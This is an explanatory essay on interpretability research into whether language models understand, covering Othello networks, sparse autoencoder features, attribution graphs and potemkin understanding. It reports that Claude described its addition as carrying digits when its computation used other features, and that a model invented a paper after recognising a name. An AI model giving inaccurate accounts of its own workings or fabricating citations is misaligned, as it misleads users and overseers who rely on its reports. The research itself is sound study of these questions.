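Networks trained on Othello did poorly at learning new tasks from a few examples. They tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal next. This fits the suspicion that such networks learn little beyond what they need for the next move. It doesn't contradict the results of the earlier interventions, because a network can represent the whole board and still rely on something simpler when it learns a new task.

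The taxi model offers a possible explanation. The internal directions that represent intersections with the same legal turns lie close together, but they are distinct enough to tell the intersections apart. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller model learned which turns were legal before it could reliably distinguish individual intersections. They argue that this grouping helps because a model that confuses two similar intersections will usually still make a legal turn. A model can therefore group situations by what can happen next and still have an accurate map, though nobody has shown that the Othello networks work this way.

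In the best-known experiment in their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. They wanted to find out whether a network that learned to make Johannes Kepler's predictions would also learn Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. In the seventeenth century, Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that its orbit was an ellipse. Newton's law later explained the ellipse, and it also applies to many other problems.

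The network predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. The researchers then trained it on a few examples that gave the force on a planet at each point in its orbit. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, these examples should have been enough for it to predict the force elsewhere, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe these predictions, the result did not resemble Newton's law, and it was different for each sample of solar systems.

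This is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require a grasp of the underlying laws, as Kepler's success had already shown for orbits. The network seems to have learned a collection of rules that work for predicting positions but don't carry over to forces. Training on prediction might still produce a general law in other cases. The network that learned modular addition did find a general method, but only under training conditions that favoured it over stored answers. Training to predict a planet's next position may not have favoured the law of gravity in a comparable way.

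## Evidence from inside large language models

Researchers who study large language models have no board or street map to compare a model's activations with, and they often don't know in advance what to look for. So they break the activations into parts and find out what each part responds to.

In the best-known studies of this kind, Anthropic researchers examined the company's own Claude models. Anthropic keeps the models' parameters private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same networks, and the company has a commercial interest in its models looking sophisticated. Both facts make work on models that anyone can download more valuable, though neither is a reason to dismiss Anthropic's results.

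### Splitting an activation into features

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more things than it has neurons, so their directions overlap, as the directions for intersections do in the taxi model. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to recover these directions. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few features chosen from a very large set.

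For an activation x, the autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ for every feature i and sets any negative strength to zero. It then adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and b is a constant. If every direction has length 1, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

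Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly by using either the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or the third alone at strength 5. The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature.

Researchers label each of the autoencoder's features after reading the passages on which it is most active. They don't specify beforehand what the features should stand for.

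Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 12 million of the features (35%) were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens.

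### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One of these features was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz mention that it also responded to "the colored bridge in SF", which doesn't include the bridge's name. Anthropic reports that discussions in Japanese, Chinese and Greek activated it too. So did pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text.

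To check the label, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 passages that activated the feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score from 0 to 3 how well each one fitted the label. The passages that activated the feature strongly all fitted well. The feature also activated more weakly on passages about similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

They then changed the feature's strength and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally replied that it had none because it was an artificial intelligence. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal strength, Claude answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, towers and cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of the model that steered every conversation towards the bridge.

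An n-gram model has nothing like this feature, because an English description, a Greek sentence and a photograph have no tokens in common. The answer about orange cables also suggests that the feature brings in facts about the bridge as well as raising the probability of its name. But the network could have learned to group these inputs from the way words and captions occur together in its training data, so the feature doesn't show that forming it requires anything more than such data.

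In ordinary use, the feature also never reaches ten times its highest normal strength. The experiment shows what the feature can do when it is amplified that far, but not how much it affects the output at its usual strength. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on LessWrong, argues that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Weak activations are much more common than strong ones, and later parts of the network receive both. A label based on the strongest examples may therefore describe only a small part of what the feature does.

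Other features group their inputs more loosely. One responds to transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Beckmann and Queloz cite a feature for eyes, found in 2025, that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to the lines of code that draw the eyes in a picture.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose parameters were still random. An automated test rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. This is a problem for using the method to show what a model has learned, because a random network has learned nothing.

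The likely explanation is that some of the input's structure survives random processing, as with the probes that got many squares right on an untrained Othello network. So an autoencoder can still find a direction for a particular word or for words that often appear together. A feature with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to represent anything.

The evidence for the Golden Gate feature is better than that. There is no reason to expect a random network to produce similar activations for a Greek sentence about the bridge and a photograph of it, and no change to its activations would make it give a fluent answer about suspension cables. So the result from random networks is a strong objection to counting interpretable features, but a much weaker one to an experiment in which changing a feature changes the output as predicted.

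Another problem is that an autoencoder's features depend partly on how researchers set it up. In the example with three directions, the penalty on total strength made one feature preferable to two, although both rebuilt the activation perfectly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this called feature splitting, where an autoencoder with more features available may divide one feature into several finer ones. Researchers have no principled way to decide which set is correct, and Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be a single correct set. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these an animal is really made of, and different ways of dividing a network may similarly suit different purposes.

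That defence works for claims about what happens when someone changes a feature, but it helps less with counting the concepts in a model. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to tell whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

### Tracing one feature's effect on another

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, so Anthropic's researchers use attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features contributed to which others on a particular input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on an 18-layer model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model.

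The researchers first build a replacement model. It keeps the original network's attention but replaces its feed-forward computations with a trained substitute made of 30 million features, most of which are inactive at any one time. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes" that supply the difference. They also hold the attention weights at the values they had in the original model.

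With the attention weights and errors fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a feature for Texas has a strength of 2, and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to the second feature. The full graph has far too many connections to read, so the researchers remove those that hardly affect the output and manually group features with similar meanings.

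The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Some agreement is guaranteed because their technique holds activations in the earlier layers at values they chose. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the words the model produces.

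Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The error nodes have no interpretation, so any step of the computation that passes through them stays hidden. The method also doesn't explain why the model attended to one earlier token and not another. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say that they chose them because the method had worked. On the other three quarters of the prompts, the model could be using shallower mechanisms, or equally sophisticated ones that the method can't detect.

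### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. It could instead use a stored, direct association between Dallas and Austin, two names that often occur together.

The attribution graph contained both the inference and the shortcut. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

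Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed groups of features one at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model named something that wasn't a capital.

In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the middle step. They ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

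The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so if the model had only associated "Dallas" with "Austin", replacing the features for Texas should not have produced the capital of California. The model must also have combined California with the request for a capital, because nobody strengthened any features for Sacramento. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention to change the answer, particularly when the replacement was not an American state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for such replacements fit less naturally into a mechanism that normally takes a state as input.

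The experiment shows that, for this prompt, the model did not rely only on a stored answer to the whole question. Sceptics can fairly point out that the step from Texas to Austin is probably just a stored association, though the same is true of most people who know that Austin is the capital.

### The same features in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and it answered correctly in all three. Of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual in the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts.

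The graphs suggest that the model handles the request in separable parts: the word "small", the operation of finding an opposite, and the language of the answer. The researchers changed each part in turn. When they replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt, whether English, French or Chinese. When they replaced the features for size with features for heat, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not the rest of the task.

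These swaps are good evidence that the model uses one mechanism for all three languages. If it had learned separate word patterns for each, we wouldn't expect features from an English sentence to produce a correct French or Chinese synonym. However, the researchers applied the synonym features at six times their strength in the English prompt, and the output changed only from about four times upwards. One important link, from the features for opposites to those for "large", also seems to depend on a change in what the model attends to, which the graphs can't show.

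To find out how common shared features are, the researchers compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. For example, if each version activated 100 features and they shared 60, the overlap would be 60/140, or about 43%. The overlap was low near the input and the output, where features relate to particular words, and much higher in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts. However, the shared features have stronger connections to English words than to words in other languages.

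### A rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It chose the most probable token at each step, so its output involved no randomness. The researchers expected the model to write a sensible line word by word and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

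Instead, the graph for the last word led back to the line break before the second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active there, before the model had produced any of the line. The researchers then suppressed both features and added one for "green" that they had found in a different poem. They tried this at each position in the text, and it changed the last word only at the line break.

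The early features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features helped promote the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the phrasing to lead up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

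At the line break in this couplet, the network was already computing something that affected its choice of a word several tokens later and of the words leading up to it. The common claim that a language model considers only one token at a time is therefore correct about the model's output but false about its computation here.

The architecture and the training objective both allow this kind of planning. Anything the network computes at the line break remains available to later positions through attention. Because the loss covers every position in a passage, training adjusts the computation at the line break partly according to how well the network predicts the end of the next line. Training on next-token prediction alone can therefore favor computations that help predict later tokens.

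The evidence has limits. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The method may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) points out that they did not report a numerical strength for their intervention, which makes it hard to judge how far it pushed the model from its normal state. In some published examples, the altered line no longer rhymes. For instance, after a first line ending in "light", the model ended the second with "verdant green". Such examples show that the features can determine the word a line builds towards, but they are weaker evidence of how the model normally makes that word rhyme.

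Other models seem to rhyme differently. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen studied the Qwen-3 family, whose parameters are public. Ameisen also worked on Anthropic's study of the rabbit couplet. To keep the models from reciting couplets from their training data, they had the 32-billion-parameter model write 985 first lines on 43 topics. Models of different sizes then added a second line. The models often found a rhyme with little planning. In simpler tasks, larger Qwen-3 models planned more successfully than smaller ones. A rhyming couplet alone is therefore not evidence of planning, and the result for Claude may not hold for other models.

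### Adding one way and explaining another

Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two routes at once. One route works with approximate sizes, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. It has a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and this feature promotes answers ending in 5. The model answers 95, which is the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

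The last-digit feature amounts to one entry in the addition table that children memorise at school, but the model also uses it in text that doesn't state a sum. In an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature was active just before the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add an interval of about 39 minutes to a starting time that ended in 6.

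Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schoolbooks. The graph for this conversation contained the same approximate and last-digit features as before, and no sign of carrying.

Training on human text, which contains many accounts of how people add, clearly explains why a language model can describe its own addition incorrectly. People also give false explanations of their own behaviour, and few could describe how they recognise a face. Still, a user can't find out whether a model understands addition by asking how it adds.

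The model also relies on an indirect mechanism to judge whether it can answer a question. Features that amount to "can't answer" are active by default, and features for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model respond as if it had information it lacked. The mechanism can also fail on its own, because the model can recognise a name without having the information needed to answer. In one case, it recognised a researcher's name, and this apparently led it to invent a paper by that researcher instead of saying it couldn't name one.

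### Words the model doesn't write

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most processing in the brain is automatic and separate, but a small part of the information becomes available to many processes at once. People can then report that information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

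To look for something similar in a language model, they measured how a small change to an activation in one layer would change what the model is likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. The effect varies with context, so they averaged it over a thousand prompts:

J = E[∂h′/∂h]

Here h is the activation in the chosen layer, and h′ is the activation in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The matrix J gives how much, on average, a small change in each number in h changes each number in h′. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and it also gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary.

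In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this result is not very surprising, because they had chosen the directions for their effect on words. They therefore split each concept's activation pattern into a part that could be built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part made up only about 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the lens directions themselves. The model's ability to report a concept thus depends on a small part of its representation of that concept.

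In another experiment, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed words related to arithmetic in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven" in later ones. It switched to the rest of "crookedly", which the model had to write next, only in the last few layers. So the network was doing arithmetic that contributed nothing to the next token.

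#### Fluency without the workspace

Anthropic published the study with invited commentaries from outside experts. One of these, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), discusses an experiment with a Spanish passage. Swapping the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made the model answer French when asked which language the passage was in. It also gave the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the country's currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. In a broader test, removing the strongest of these representations left most of the model's basic abilities intact but impaired its performance on tasks that need flexible reasoning.

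Both sides of the dispute about understanding can use this experiment. A sceptic can point out that the model writes fluent Spanish without the representation it uses to answer questions about Spanish, so fluency is poor evidence of anything more than automatic processing. A defender can reply that this representation is something more, and that the researchers could identify and change it. Both have a reason to look at reasoning tasks and put less weight on how natural the text sounds.

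Gurnee and colleagues claim that these representations have several of the functions of a global workspace. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and they don't claim it has the full architecture that the theory describes in the brain. They found no clearly separate processors that compete to enter the workspace. The effects they measured also occur in a single pass through the layers, whereas signals in the brain circulate and sustain one another.

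Their tool finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. It also produces a list of words even when the activation represents nothing that a word describes well. A readable list is therefore only suggestive, and the swaps provide stronger evidence.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but think that one typical feature of conscious access still needs to be demonstrated. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends to enter the workspace completely or not at all. Later analyses by Anthropic showed the model settling on one reading of ambiguous evidence, which suggests something similar. In another invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues are less sure that the word "workspace" fits. They argue that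 if the network isn't divided into modules, it is unclear what it would mean to broadcast information to all modules. They still think the results are strong evidence against the view that language models only repeat learned associations.

Some of this work no longer depends on Claude. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public parameters and published the replication with commentary. Working for a competing developer doesn't make him disinterested, but he has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic's model. *J-Space*, an article from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also reproduces a small example on an open model, so readers with a suitable computer can try the lens themselves.

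## Whether representing a meaning amounts to understanding it

Even if a language model represents what a sentence is about, it may not understand the sentence. Williams and colleagues note that people in machine learning sometimes call any pattern of activations between input and output a "representation", and in that sense even a random network has representations. Philosophers set stricter conditions, but a system can meet those too without understanding anything.

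### Three conditions for a representation

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) separates representation from information by contrasting a thermometer with a rock warmed by the sun. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of doing so. Information in this sense is always true, and the rock can't misrepresent anything. The thermometer can, because it will give the wrong temperature for a room if someone holds a match under it.

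In "Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing" (2023), Harding turned this idea into three conditions that researchers can test in a network. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists them as information, use and misrepresentation:

1. The pattern of activations carries information about the property in question.
2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
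3. The pattern could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

According to Beckmann and Queloz, both Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026) require that the network exploit the state in a way that explains why its behaviour succeeds, so a state that merely has some effect does not count as "used".

Harding includes the third condition because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Yetman replies that neither explains anything alone, and leaves the condition out. Yetman also objects that Harding's conditions tie a representation to one task. This matters for understanding because someone who understands the word "bridge" can use it in many tasks.

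An account of representation has to leave room for error. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state can carry only true information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing required carrying information in his sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

Most accounts of representation use function to explain how a representation can be wrong. A thermometer gets its function from its maker, but nobody assigns functions to the directions in a network's activations. Beckmann and Queloz adopt Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer, that training is a form of selection. If training kept a state because it tracked something, then tracking that thing is the state's function, and the state is in error when it becomes active for something else.

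### A board square and a bridge

The Othello network's record of a single square, such as E6, meets these conditions well. Probes can read from it who holds the square, and the interventions showed that the network uses it to choose moves. This use also explains why the network succeeds, because which moves are legal depends partly on who holds E6.

After an intervention, the record is wrong about the actual game, but only because a researcher changed it. The taxi model is a more natural case of misrepresentation. It made some illegal turns when its signal for the wrong intersection was the strongest, and that error explains those turns.

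The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a less clear case. It carries information about whether a text or picture concerns the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that it might have been a feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks, but they rule this out because its strongest responses are only to the Golden Gate Bridge. But it also responds weakly to other monuments. That could be a small error about the Golden Gate Bridge or a correct sign that the text concerns something similar, and we can't tell which without first deciding what the feature represents.

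Beckmann and Queloz argue that Claude misapplied a concept when it claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Yet Claude made that claim only when researchers artificially held a feature associated with the bridge at ten times its normal maximum. The result shows an error only if the feature already has the function of representing the bridge.

A system can meet all three conditions for representing something without understanding it. A thermostat has a sensor that carries information about the temperature of a room, and it uses that information to switch the boiler on and off. Engineers put the sensor there for that purpose, and it gives a wrong reading if someone puts a lamp next to it. Nobody thinks the thermostat understands temperature. So even if a model represents what a sentence is about, we need another premise to conclude that it understands the sentence, about what kind of representations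 it has or what it can do with them.

### Jet streams in a climate model

Some sceptics doubt that networks have representations at all. A network that predicts a complicated process well has to compress it, and efficient compression produces internal quantities that correlate with whatever drives the process. Finding such a quantity therefore doesn't show that it represents anything.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a version of this objection from an anonymous reviewer. A climate model may contain no variable for the jet streams, the fast bands of wind high in the atmosphere, but they appear in the winds it simulates, and someone who knew what to look for could train a classifier to detect them. We wouldn't say that the climate model understands jet streams, so the reviewer asks why we should say that Othello-GPT understands the board because a probe can find it.

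They give three replies. The first is that linear probes can read the board, so the network stores it in a simple and orderly form. This reply seems weak because a linear probe computes a weighted sum, and the average wind speed in one band of the simulated atmosphere is also a weighted sum.

The second is that the network's internal arrangement resembles the board. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the probes' directions in two dimensions, the directions for neighbouring squares lay next to each other, and the board's rows and columns were visible. But Li and colleagues had seen a fainter grid even with probes trained on random transformations of the moves, so the probing method may produce part of the pattern. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this and say they did not test whether the network uses the arrangement.

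Their third reply is that the interventions show the board record affects the network's moves. This is much better evidence, but it doesn't fully answer the objection either, because shifting the simulated jet stream northwards in a weather model would also change the track of the simulated storms.

The two patterns exist for different reasons. Training shaped Othello-GPT's activations to track the squares because tracking them helped to predict moves. The simulated jet stream follows from general equations for the motion of air, and nobody selected it for the information it carries. So the best answer to the objection combines the interventions with the network's training history. But this only establishes that the network represents the board, which isn't enough to show that it understands the board, since a climate model with an explicit jet-stream variable wouldn't understand jet streams.

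### Bridges or text about bridges

A sceptic can accept that a language model has representations and still deny that they are about the world. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, which is what it represents. They leave open whether language models represent facts about real things or only the grammar and distribution of words.

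Beckmann and Queloz's own account of training gives this sceptic some support. They argue that a model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the distinction helps it predict tokens. One could conclude that the feature's function is to indicate which words are likely to follow, not to represent the bridge itself.

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are mostly flies. Its visual state might represent flies, or just small, dark, moving things, and its ordinary behaviour fits both descriptions. The Othello network raises the same problem in an extreme form, because the list of moves determines the board. Anything that tracks the state of square E6 also tracks a complicated property of the list, and the two coincide in every legal game.

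When many writers make the same mistake, what people write differs from what is true. If most websites give the wrong year for a treaty, a state that represents what people write should follow the websites, but a state that represents when the treaty was signed should not. Even a network trained only to predict text might need both, since it also has to predict what careful historians write about treaties.

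Researchers have looked for internal states that distinguish true statements from false ones. According to Williams and colleagues, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reported such a state. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the probes, which are classifiers trained to detect these states, did not generalise properly. They also objected that nobody had shown that the models used what the probes detected. Marks and Tegmark responded in 2024 with better test data and with experiments that altered the models' activations.

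Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for a belief-like state in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Roughly, the state should usually be right (accuracy), respect logic, so that a model doesn't treat a sentence and its negation as both true (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and affect what the model does (use). A state can meet these requirements to varying degrees. If a state met them all and also followed the truth where most writers are wrong, it would be hard to describe as representing only the distribution of words.

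Some methods can't settle such questions. In one popular technique, researchers repeatedly erase from a network's activations whatever a linear probe could use to detect a property, then check whether the network does worse at its task. As Williams and colleagues report, Harding argues that this technique can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from a confounding one. For example, if nearly all the plural nouns in a test end in "s", erasing the information that a noun is plural may also erase information about its spelling.

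Understanding a sentence also takes more than representing the things it mentions. "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog" mention the same animal, man and act, so a list of active features for the three would not distinguish the two sentences. Williams and colleagues ask whether, and how, models build representations of whole claims out of representations of objects and properties. They also point out that believing a house is on fire differs from intending to set it on fire, although both involve the claim "the house is on fire". So even a complete list of the things a model represents would leave out much of what a reader grasps.

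### Searle's room with a board in it

People who accept Searle's Chinese Room argument may say that this internal structure is only more symbol manipulation. Suppose the man in Searle's room, following his rule book, keeps a tray of black and white counters, rearranges them as Chinese characters arrive, and consults the tray before he answers. The people outside are describing a game of Othello, and the tray matches their board. The man now uses an accurate record of the game, but he still understands no Chinese and doesn't know that the counters stand for anything.

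The discovery of internal representations therefore does not refute Searle's conclusion, which applied to any program, including one that keeps such a record. It does not refute the systems reply either, since someone who thought the whole room might understand Chinese can think the same of the room with the tray.

Beckmann and Queloz retell a story by Kenneth Li that suggests the opposite conclusion. Two friends often play Othello near a window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which can't see the board, begins to call out moves that are nearly always legal. On its perch the friends find two kinds of seed arranged like the discs on the board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. It seems obvious that the crow is keeping track of the game.

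The man with the tray and the crow with the seeds do much the same thing, so the record alone can't explain why people judge them differently. People already believe that a crow perceives and remembers. In Searle's story, we know that the man understands English and not Chinese, and we naturally turn to him to find out what is going on in the room. A language model isn't similar enough to the man or the crow for either story to settle whether it understands.

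A sceptic can also reject the three conditions as too weak. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* mentions philosophers who demand more of mental content. Jerry Fodor requires a state to depend causally in the right way on what it refers to, and Ruth Millikan requires it to have a suitable history of selection. A defender can argue that the writers of the training text connect the model's states to the world and that training is a suitable kind of selection. Searle's requirement is harder to satisfy, because he makes consciousness a condition of genuine content. Evidence about features and circuits can't show that a model meets that condition unless it is also evidence of consciousness.

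### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Other sceptics, without relying on a demanding theory of content, say that models wouldn't make the mistakes they do if they understood. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. They argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

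They call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages that were all façade. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to every definition or example that counts as valid on that interpretation, and 0 to every other one. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

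if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to test whether they understand it. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. The test may fail for a model that can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would. A model that answers all the questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept has potemkin understanding.

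Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The results below are potemkin rates, where 0 is perfect.

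| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For classification, the researchers doubled the error rate so that a rate of 1 means guessing. An overall rate of 0.55 therefore means models misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, which is still a poor result for models that had just defined the concepts correctly.

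A model might have a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept. To check, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, in under 2%. In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded their own answers. The grades differed from the expected result about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average.

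Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate from this last test a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also fail to notice some of its wrong answers. But this assumes that every disagreement reveals a misunderstanding. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. It may have lost track of the generations while grading, as people do with family trees, without misunderstanding what a cousin is.

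The researchers' framework also holds people and models to different standards. They describe people by the interpretation they hold, ignoring their slips, but judge models by their actual answers. To defend the difficulty of the tasks, they give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but no scores from people who took the same test. Students sometimes recite a definition of strict dominance and then fail to find it in a game.

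The researchers tried a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and correct answers to some classification questions. It helped only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of answering all ten correctly.

### When a failure counts against an ability

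Arguments from failure have a general form, which Grzankowski and colleagues set out in three steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They compare the model to a student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The teacher would be right to suspect that the student had memorised the answers. But the argument works only if nothing else explains the failure. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. Someone who knows English grammar may still garble a sentence when tired.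 Grzankowski and colleagues cite Millière and Rathkopf, who argue that extra demands in a task, limits on computation or interference between mechanisms could similarly hide a model's competence.

Language models used to have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit on perception. Some of the failures with rhymes may have a similar cause, since tokens don't show spelling directly and spelling is itself an unreliable guide to sound. Tokenization doesn't explain the failures with game theory.

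People also make systematic mistakes about things they understand. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's. Early and smaller language models often gave the same answer. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" may confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. We don't conclude from such mistakes that people can't understand questions or remember words.

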